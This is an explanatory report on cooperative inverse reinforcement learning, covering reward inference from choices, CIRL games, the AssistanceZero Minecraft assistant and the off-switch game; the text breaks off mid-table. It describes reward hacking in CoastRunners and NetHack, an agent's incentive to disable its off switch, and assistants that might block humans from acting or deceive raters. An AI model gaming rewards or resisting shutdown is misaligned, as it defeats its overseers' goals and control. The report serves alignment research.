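# Learning reward functions from off-switch and proxy feedback in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

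## Why a reward has to be inferred, and how choices serve as evidence

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a framework for designing artificial agents that serve a person's goals without knowing those goals in advance. The agent starts with a range of hypotheses about what the person wants and treats what she does as evidence for or against each one. Researchers have paid particular attention to two kinds of evidence, her decision to switch the agent off and the imperfect statement of her goals that she writes for it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the framework in 2016 and had published formal models of both kinds by 2017. In these models, the human is the person with the goals, and the agent, which many of the papers call a robot, is the learner.

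### Rewards, and how written ones go wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function that assigns numbers to states, and a horizon, which is how long the task lasts. Some versions replace the horizon with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as an assumption, which can be wrong, about how the designer has represented the state.

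A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions that occurs in one complete run.

Much of the work on learning rewards assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature is some measurable property of a trajectory, such as the number of grass squares a delivery robot crosses or whether it reaches its target. With the features in a list φ(ξ) and a weight for each in a list θ, the reward is the weighted sum

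r(ξ) = θᵀφ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

If each grass square subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching the target adds 10, the robot will cross nine squares of grass to get there but not eleven. Once the features are fixed, the weights determine the goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this kind of weighted reward for tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how a driver trades off the different things they care about.

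Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that an MDP defines optimal behaviour for a given reward function but doesn't specify where that function comes from. In practice a designer writes it, and it may not capture what she wants. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the best-known case in *AI Finds A Way*. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are meant to win the race, but they also earn points for knocking over targets along the track. Researchers trained an agent on the game score, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, hitting the targets, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

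The agent optimised its reward well. Dharna and colleagues think the same score would probably not have led to circling on a track with no lagoon, or with the targets laid out a little differently. So a reward can pass every test its designer thinks of and still fail on the next track. Designers also can't always reward only the outcome they care about. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone. Designers therefore use the game score instead, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

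A proxy reward is the reward function that a designer writes down. The true reward is the one she intends, and she may be unable to state its weights θ.

### Working backwards from behaviour

If people cannot reliably write down the true reward, a learner might still recover it from what they do. This problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it an early formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

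Many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action optimal in every state. This degenerate case comes up in the proofs of *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other ambiguities are less trivial. Suppose the boat's reward had two features, finishing position and points, and a learner watched a skilled human race on a track where all the targets sit along the fastest line. Her driving would fit a weight on winning alone, a weight on points alone, or any mixture. The learner could distinguish these only on a track with a lagoon. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the remaining rewards the "feasible set". The ambiguity persists whether one models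 the human as perfectly optimal or as noisy.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts that some early algorithms used a max-margin heuristic to pick a single reward from the set. Roughly, they preferred a reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead kept the whole set and put a probability distribution over it, combining prior knowledge with the evidence of the expert's actions. This distribution is the learner's belief, called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. The Bayesian version matters for off switches and proxy rewards because a learner that has committed to one reward can't tell which of its conclusions the evidence supports and which depend on the heuristic's choice among the candidates,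 so it has no reason to be careful where the remaining candidates disagree.

To update its belief, the learner needs a likelihood for each candidate reward, which is the probability that a human with that reward would have done what this human did.

### The choice model

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a form of that likelihood that covers most kinds of human feedback. They treat whatever the human does as a choice, usually an implicit one, from a set of alternatives. The model has two components besides the reward.

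The option set C contains the alternatives the person is assumed to have chosen from. Sometimes it is explicit, as when the learner shows her two trajectories and asks which she prefers. When she demonstrates a task, it is implicit and contains every trajectory she could have produced. When she presses an off switch, the options are stopping the learner and letting it continue. When she writes a proxy reward, the options are the reward functions she might have written.

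The other is the grounding ψ, a rule that says which learner behaviour each option stands for. The learner needs one because rewards attach to trajectories, and a sentence or a button press is not a trajectory. For example, the instruction "Do not go over the water" stands for all the trajectories that stay off the water, each equally likely, so the instruction's reward is the average of their rewards.

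Given both, the probability that a human with reward r picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several trajectories, its expected reward goes in the exponent. The odds between any two options are exp(β × the difference in their rewards), so adding 100 to the reward of every option changes nothing. The literature calls a human who behaves this way Boltzmann-rational or noisily rational. She makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

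The parameter β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β goes to infinity she always picks the best option. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divide by β instead of multiplying by it, so their human is perfectly rational at 0 and random at infinity. The default β = 2 in the experiments of *Should Robots be Obedient?* is therefore β = 0.5 in this report.

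### One update, worked

The learner combines the likelihood with its prior by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

Suppose two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, are equally likely at the start, and a human chooses option A over option B. A is 2 units better than B under r₁ and 2 units worse under r₂. With β = 1, a human with r₁ picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, and a human with r₂ picks it with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. Seeing the human choose A therefore raises the probability of r₁ from 0.5 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

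With β = 0.1 the two likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.45, and belief in r₁ rises only to 0.55. The learner has seen the same choice, but it now expects a human who wanted B to pick A by mistake nearly half the time. Each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of r₁ by e^(2β), so if the choices are independent given the reward, it takes ten of them at β = 0.1 to match one at β = 1. The result also depends on the prior. A learner that began with 0.9 on r₂ would still put 0.55 on it after one choice at β = 1.

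The option set affects the result as much as β does, but its effect is harder to see. Suppose there was a third option, C, which is 2 units better than A under r₁ and exactly as good as A under r₂. The human still picks A, with β = 1. A human with r₁ would pick A with a probability of only 0.12, because she would usually choose C, and a human with r₂ would pick A with a probability of 0.11. Belief in r₁ therefore ends at 0.52. A learner that did not realise C was available would have reached 0.88 from the same choice. Jeon and colleagues identify this as a drawback of implicit option sets, which let the learner consider alternatives that nobody could have enumerated. Because the learner never observes the set, it may assume the wrong one.

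The same mechanism lets a learner infer more from an instruction than its literal content. A learner told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. But the human could have told it to stay where it was, and that instruction would have had a higher expected reward if she wanted it to stand still. Her choice not to give that instruction is evidence that she wants something else.

As β goes to infinity, the likelihood of any option that is not the best goes to zero, and a choice turns into a hard constraint:

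r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every c′ in C

In the two-option example, r₂ drops out. For linear rewards, preferring trajectory ξ₁ to ξ₂ implies θᵀ(φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0, which cuts the space of possible weights θ in half along a plane. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the reward has three features: walking on a rug, getting the rug dirty, and reaching a goal. When the human prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, her choice rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug. It gives no information about the goal feature, which cancels because both paths reach the goal. A demonstration of the same path rules out more rewards, because its option set also includes paths that never reach the goal.

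Hard constraints are convenient to compute with, but if the human makes one mistake, the true reward gets probability zero and no later evidence can raise it. They also never eliminate the reward that is zero everywhere, which satisfies every constraint with equality. A finite β handles both cases better. Under the zero reward, the human would choose at random, so her choice in the two-option example has probability 0.5, compared with 0.88 under r₁. The zero reward becomes less probable relative to r₁ each time she chooses consistently.

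### Why an exponential

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. They model a human whose expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. The exponential model is the maximum-entropy distribution over options that meets this condition, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond it, and its β falls as ε grows. In the two-option example, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.24 units per choice and β = 0.1 to a loss of 0.90, while pure guessing would lose 1.

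This is a reasonable argument for a default, but it shows less than it may seem to. It constrains only how well the human does on average, which is a looser condition than Simon's picture of someone who takes any option above a threshold. With only two options, as with an off switch, the average loss already determines the probability of a mistake, so maximising entropy adds nothing. The substantive assumption is that β stays the same across choices, whatever is at stake. At β = 1, the human errs 45 percent of the time when the options differ by 0.2 units, 12 percent when they differ by 2, and less than 1 percent when they differ by 5. Whether real people's error rates change in this way is an empirical question.

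*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) provides a second line of support. It collects derivations of the same formula from economics, information theory and psychology, and adds a new one. Several of them rely on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that how strongly someone favours A over B should not depend on what else is on offer. If the odds between two options depend only on the difference d in their value, through some function f, then consistency across three options requires f(d₁) · f(d₂) = f(d₁ + d₂), and the only increasing functions with that property are exponentials. With only two options, this requirement does not apply, so any increasing function of the difference will do.

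The model's most obvious failure also comes from the independence condition. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula assigns 91 percent of the probability to the paraphrases and 9 percent to the other response, only because there are more paraphrases. A learner that pads its option set with near-copies will misjudge what the human was likely to choose, and therefore what her choice implies about her reward.

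None of these derivations determines β. Doubling all the rewards and halving β gives identical predictions, so choices can identify only the product of the two. Milli and colleagues encounter this problem when their learner searches for the weights that best explain a single human order. If some weights make the order optimal, larger multiples of them always fit slightly better, so no best fit exists unless the size of θ is capped. Jeon and colleagues restrict the weights in their experiments to vectors of length one, which makes β meaningful but doesn't determine its value. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual practice is to treat β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback, so the learner's confidence after any given choice depends heavily on a value chosen in advance.

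## The cooperative game between a human and a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the human acts as though nobody were learning from her. But someone who knows that an assistant is watching has reason to act differently. If she is cooking and the assistant doesn't know which dish she has in mind, she might reach first for the ingredient that identifies it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game in which both players receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function.

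### The elements of the game

A CIRL game consists of the following elements:

- S, the set of world states, which both players can see.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the learner.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. Only the human observes which θ in this set is the true one, and it stays the same throughout the game.
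- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward, which is identical for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probability distribution that generates the starting state and θ. Both players know it, so it serves as the learner's prior.
- γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀, and the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state and act, and each sees what the other did. The learner's policy may depend on all the states and actions it has seen so far, but not on the rewards, which would give away information about θ.

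The learner's objective in a CIRL game is always to maximise the human's reward, and learning about θ only makes it better at doing so. A simpler design would have the learner infer the human's reward function and adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that if a person's behaviour in the morning shows that she wants coffee, a learner that copied her reward function would then try to get coffee for itself. A learner in a CIRL game would instead make coffee for her.

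Copying has a second flaw, which is harder to fix. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do. Standard inverse reinforcement learning excludes this behavior because it assumes that the human is simply doing the task as well as she can. An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP, included an assistant that helped a person reach an unknown goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. CIRL makes her a player who can choose actions to inform the learner. Although the reward function has no term for teaching, she teaches because a better-informed learner earns more of the reward they share.

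### One planner in place of two

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, and the optimal pair maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Finding it looks very hard because the human's best action depends on what the learner believes, which depends on how the learner expects her to act, which depends on what she expects it to believe. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes this as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. For general problems in which several agents share a reward but see different things, the known algorithms take doubly exponential time.

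CIRL games are easier because the players' information differs only in that the human knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for a single agent, a coordinator who sees the states and both players' actions but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table with one action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her own θ.

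The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state and plans using a probability distribution over possible states. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A game with 100 world states and 5 possible rewards has 500. In the general problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private history of observations, which grows with every step.

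Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), proves that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the original game. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies, because the learner has no private information and the decision rule accounts for the human's private information. Conversely, each player can work out the coordinator's instructions and carry out their own part.

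The learner can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. In any POMDP, the probability distribution over hidden states is enough to choose an optimal action. Here everyone observes s, so only θ is uncertain, and the coordinator's distribution over θ is the same as the learner's. A demonstration or a correction therefore matters to the learner's later choices only through its effects on the world and on the belief. To compute the belief, however, the learner has to know the human's decision rule, which supplies the likelihood for each update.

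With this reduction, the number of choices the coordinator has grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |A^H|^|Θ| decision rules and one of the learner's |A^R| actions. If each player has four actions, there are 64 combinations with two possible rewards and 16,384 with six.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small apprenticeship game to prove that acting as an expert can be the wrong way to teach. In an apprenticeship game, the human acts in a learning phase and the learner then acts alone in a deployment phase. Each phase in their example is a single action.

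The players make paperclips and staples, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The learner's prior over θ is uniform on that range. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The learner can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose the human ignores the learner and maximises the reward of her own action. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Making one of each is as good as the alternatives only when θ is exactly 0.5, and the rule is that she then makes one of each.

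If a learner that knows this rule sees two staples, it has a uniform belief over θ from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It will get no more evidence, so its best policy is to maximise the reward at the mean θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this result for the deployment phase of every apprenticeship game. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the learner makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. After seeing one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while either alternative is worth 45.

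Now let the human take this response into account. Her choice determines the whole output:

| The human makes | The learner then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

She is indifferent between the first two rows when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. She is indifferent between the last two when θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, her best choice is to make one of each, although an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5.

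When θ = 0.49, the human would earn 1.02 by making two staples but earns 1 by making one of each, so she gives up 0.02. In response, the learner makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1.

The learner has no reason to change its response once she adopts the new rule. Two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, so staples are still best, and one of each means that θ lies in a range centred on 0.5. Each policy is the best response to the other, which the thesis calls a pedagogic equilibrium.

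The example proves that teaching can beat expert behaviour, but the average benefit is small. Teaching changes the outcome for only about 11 percent of the possible values of θ and raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

The benefit was much larger in an experiment that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran with a simulated human. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the learner then controls the robot alone from a random starting position. The reward is linear in features that measure how close the robot is to certain points on the grid. The learner uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models whole trajectories as noisily rational.

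The expert demonstration maximises the human's own reward. Computing the ideal instructive demonstration would mean planning over all the beliefs the learner might reach, so the researchers used an approximation. They first calculated φ_θ, the feature totals that the learner would expect on average from a human with the true θ. The human then picks the trajectory ξ that maximises

θᵀφ(ξ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²

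where η sets how much reward she will sacrifice to make her demonstration resemble that average. On a map with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, and the learner found out about little else. The instructive demonstration visited both.

The experiment tested each kind of demonstration on 500 sampled reward functions, with 3 features and with 10. The measure was regret, the reward that the learner loses by not knowing θ. Instructive demonstrations cut regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10, according to the figures in Hadfield-Menell's thesis. With 10 features, the distance between the inferred and true rewards fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the learner presumably behaved better because the instructive demonstration conveyed the parts of the reward that affected its decisions.

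A follow-up experiment varied the β that the learner assumed for the human. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. With β near 0, the learner learns almost nothing from her behaviour. With a very high β, it expects her to follow the single best trajectory, and many different rewards share the same best trajectory, so she can't show which reward she has. A learner that expects some noise also expects the frequency of slightly worse trajectories to vary with θ, which gives her more ways to show her reward.

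### When the learner expects to be taught

In these experiments only the human adapts, while the learner still interprets her demonstration as an expert's. Fisac and colleagues draw on research into how people teach one another to model a learner that interprets the human's actions as teaching. Their human is noisily rational, but the exponent in her choice probabilities uses Q, the reward the pair can expect from then on, given how the learner will act on its updated belief. The learner uses the same formula as its likelihood. The probability of her action and the learner's inference from it therefore depend on each other. Fisac and colleagues look for probabilities and beliefs that are consistent with each other at each step, working backwards from the end of the game.

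In their cooking example, the human wants soup and the learner starts out expecting salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. A learner that reads her actions literally fails to work out that she wants soup. A learner that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases. With four recipes and no initial leaning towards any of them, the pair's chances of cooking the right one were as follows:

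| Human's β | Literal learner, human ignores its inferences | Each takes account of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps least when the human is very noisy, since her signals are then unreliable too. The figures in the right-hand column also assume that the learner's model of the human is exactly right.

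A perfectly rational human succeeds only 71 percent of the time with a literal learner, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, explain how such failures arise. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is either a shape that needs both new blocks at the side or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A human who wants the first shape must place her block at the side. One who wants the L is indifferent, so a literal learner expects her to choose the side half the time. Seeing a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the first shape had prior probability b, its posterior probability can't exceed 2b/(1 + b), however rational the human is.

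If b is below 1/3, this ceiling is below one half, and the robot completes the L whatever the human does. A learner that expects teaching can treat a block at the side as a sign of the other shape, because someone who wants the L loses nothing by placing her block on top. As the modelled human approaches perfect rationality, the learner's posterior for the other shape approaches 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever the human can signal every goal without losing any reward. Their algorithm finds the pair about as quickly as planning with a known goal. Many tasks won't meet the condition. In the paperclip game, for example, signalling reduces the reward by 0.02 when θ = 0.49.

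### Faster planning

For games where signals do cost something, the number of decision rules remained an obstacle. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed it. POMDP algorithms build up plans for the learner, each of which consists of an action now and a further plan for every action the human might take in reply. For each plan σ they store a list α_σ, which gives the reward the plan would earn in every hidden state (s, θ). The learner doesn't know θ, so it has to average over the list. The human does know θ, so one entry tells her exactly what the plan is worth. The algorithm can therefore compute her best action for each θ directly, with no need to search through all the decision rules:

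α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · α_v(a^H)(s′, θ)

The sum runs over the next states s′, a^R is the plan's first action, and v(a^H) is the plan that follows if the human does a^H. The number of actions to consider at each step falls from |A^H|^|Θ|·|A^R| to |A^R|, and the result is still optimal. To model a human who makes mistakes, one replaces the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by the probability that she takes each one.

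Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game with two ingredients. With three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. They also adapted approximate algorithms in the same way and handled a game with about 10^10 states.

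Solving larger games also made it possible to examine the strategies in the solutions. In one game, a sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The learner begins with the meat. If the human wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she waits. She would not wait if she were cooking alone. But the pair can prepare four portions in two rounds and the sandwich needs only three, so she can use one turn to signal that she wants a sandwich.

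The learner can also make the human's behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that announces its policy before the human chooses hers. In one example, the learner unlocks doors in a maze while the human walks to a target that the learner doesn't know. Each choice of doors gives her a different maze, and her routes through several mazes narrow down the target faster than repeated walks through one.

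### Building houses in Minecraft

All these games are small. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies used around ten possible rewards or fewer, and introduces a game with more than 10^400. In this game, an assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan. They build in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1, whether the player or the assistant makes it.

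Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. The assistant's early guesses about the house are mostly wrong, so it learned mainly that placing blocks is bad and ended up doing almost nothing. Even with adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, it built only 7 percent of the house. The researchers warn that training with this reward is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

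The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the history so far to predict which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to simulate possible continuations and picks the most promising action. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess. In those games, the rules determine what follows from each move.

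The assistant needs a model of the human to train with. Models that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. The chosen model combines the two approaches, using the imitation model to guide a search for rewarding actions. The assistant was then trained as a best response to this human model, which was held fixed. This aims for less than the optimal pair of policies, since the simulated human doesn't change her signals to suit the assistant.

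The trained assistant built 26 percent of the house and cut the human model's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average and needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. An expert human assistant scored 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the trained assistant handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

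Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward deception. An assistant in an assistance game earns the true reward whether or not the human notices what it did. But they didn't train an assistant on human ratings, so the comparison with RLHF is untested. They argue that rating single actions would make little sense in Minecraft, where more than half of the assistant's actions are usually movements and it is hard to judge whether stepping left is better than going up. They instead compared their assistant with one trained by supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF, in which a model imitates an expert assistant. The imitator built 3 percent of the house and scored 1.7 with real people, which is good evidence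 against pure imitation in this setting. Training their own assistant relied on knowing the true plan of every practice house, but nobody has such a plan for most things people want from an assistant.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by treating messages as actions and having a language model play the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a game of this kind, called a "conversational assistance game", and uses it to decide when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. The researchers test the assistant on a different simulated user from the one it plans with, because a deployed assistant would not have a perfect model of its user either.

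### Coordination that nobody has agreed to

An optimal pair of policies is the best two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such coordination is unrealistic, because it assumes someone can program both players. A designer can program the learner but can influence the human only indirectly.

Even if both players reason well, they may settle on different codes. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but a code in which blue means red works equally well as long as both players use it. If only one of them does, the learner fetches the wrong object every time. The players can also get stuck without a code. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a learning phase with several equally good routes, followed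 by a deployment phase with a new kind of terrain that the human may like or dislike. She could use her choice of route to signal whether she likes it. But if she picks at random and the learner ignores her choice, neither gains by being the only one to change.

In the block-stacking example, a learner that wrongly expects the human to teach can do worse than a literal learner. Suppose the human wants the L with probability 0.8 and doesn't teach, so she starts an L with a side block half the time. A literal learner always builds the L and is right 80 percent of the time. A learner that expects teaching mistakes half of her Ls for the other shape and is right only 60 percent of the time. It would always be right with a human who does teach. So whether a learner should expect teaching depends on whether people teach. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs that they do in a pilot study,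 which they call very preliminary.

The players might instead learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for a human and an assistant who play many rounds, in which her preference may change from one round to the next. Over time, their average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that researchers believe to be hard. The players no longer need a prior agreement, but the assistant has to see the reward after every round, which a learner in the original game does not. The human also has to follow an algorithm that repeatedly computes a joint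 plan for both players and carries out her half, while the assistant can use any of a broad family of learning algorithms.

### Switch-offs and written rewards as moves

The definition of a CIRL game doesn't restrict what the human's actions can be, so A^H can be the set of options for a switch-off or for a written proxy. In the off-switch game, the human moves after the learner has proposed an action and waited, and θ determines what that action is worth to her. Inverse reward design has the form of an apprenticeship game, as Hadfield-Menell notes in his thesis. The human writes the proxy θ̃ during the learning phase, with the training environment in mind, and the learner acts on its own in deployment.

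A written reward function earns nothing until the learner acts on it, and switching the learner off is valuable for what it prevents. The human writes the proxy before the learner has done anything, so it has to cover situations she may not have thought of. She decides whether to press the switch after seeing a particular proposal, and her decision is direct evidence about that proposal only.

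## The off-switch game and what a switch-off reveals

An off switch protects people only while it works, and an agent that maximises a fixed reward often has a reason to disable it. Stuart Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to disable its switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent would leave the switch alone if it is unsure what the human wants and treats her use of the switch as evidence of what she wants.

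### Why a fixed reward fails

Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, a talk on the same work, begins with an agent that treats the human as part of its surroundings. She presses the switch with probability q, whatever the agent is about to do. The designer has fixed one reward for running, R_on, and another for being off, R_off. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it can expect

q · R_off + (1 − q) · R_on

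This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the larger of the two rewards. Suppose running is worth 10, being off is worth 0 and q is 0.3. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 7, but disabling it is worth 10. If the designer raised the reward for being off to 12, leaving the switch alone would be worth 10.6, but the agent would get 12 by switching itself off immediately. For almost any choice of rewards, the agent will either disable its switch, which is dangerous, or switch itself off, which makes it useless.

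If the two rewards are exactly equal, the agent is indifferent. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this approach in 2015, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues read their result as showing that indifference is the best this approach can achieve. An indifferent agent doesn't resist the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists two other proposals. One is an agent that cannot learn that anyone might shut it down. The other is an agent that prefers to be off and shuts itself down as soon as it can do damage.

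### The rules of the game

The off-switch game is a small CIRL game. The learner is considering a single action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the learner has only a belief about it. Being off is worth 0 by convention, so a negative U means the action is worse than being off, though it may not do harm.

The learner moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling her what it proposes to do and waiting. If it defers, she either presses the switch or lets it proceed. Both players receive the same payoff:

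| The learner | She would press | She would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| acts at once | U | U |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| defers | 0 | U |

Wängberg and colleagues point out that the game describes any decision an agent could hand over to a human, with or without a physical switch.

### The gain from deferring

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U proceed. Deferring is then worth the average of π(U) · U over the learner's belief. Without her, the learner would act if the average of U were positive and switch itself off otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define Δ as the difference:

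Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

The learner does best by deferring when Δ is positive and by deciding for itself when Δ is negative.

A perfectly rational human lets the action proceed when U is zero or more and presses the switch when U is negative. To find Δ for her, split the learner's belief into its good and bad parts:

G = P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0]

L = P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]

G is the benefit the learner expects from the cases in which the action is good, and L is the loss it expects from the cases in which the action is bad. Neither can be negative. Acting at once collects both, so it is worth G − L. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth G, because she stops every bad action and no good one. Therefore

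Δ = G − max{G − L, 0} = min{L, G}

This proves the theorem. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the learner gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. Deferring avoids the loss L that comes with acting and keeps the benefit G that switching off gives up, so its gain over the best alternative is the smaller of L and G.

Suppose the learner believes that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then G is 7 and L is 6. Acting is worth 1, deferring is worth 7, and Δ is 6. The gain changes as follows when the learner gives a different probability to the good outcome:

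| Probability that U = +10 | Acting | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
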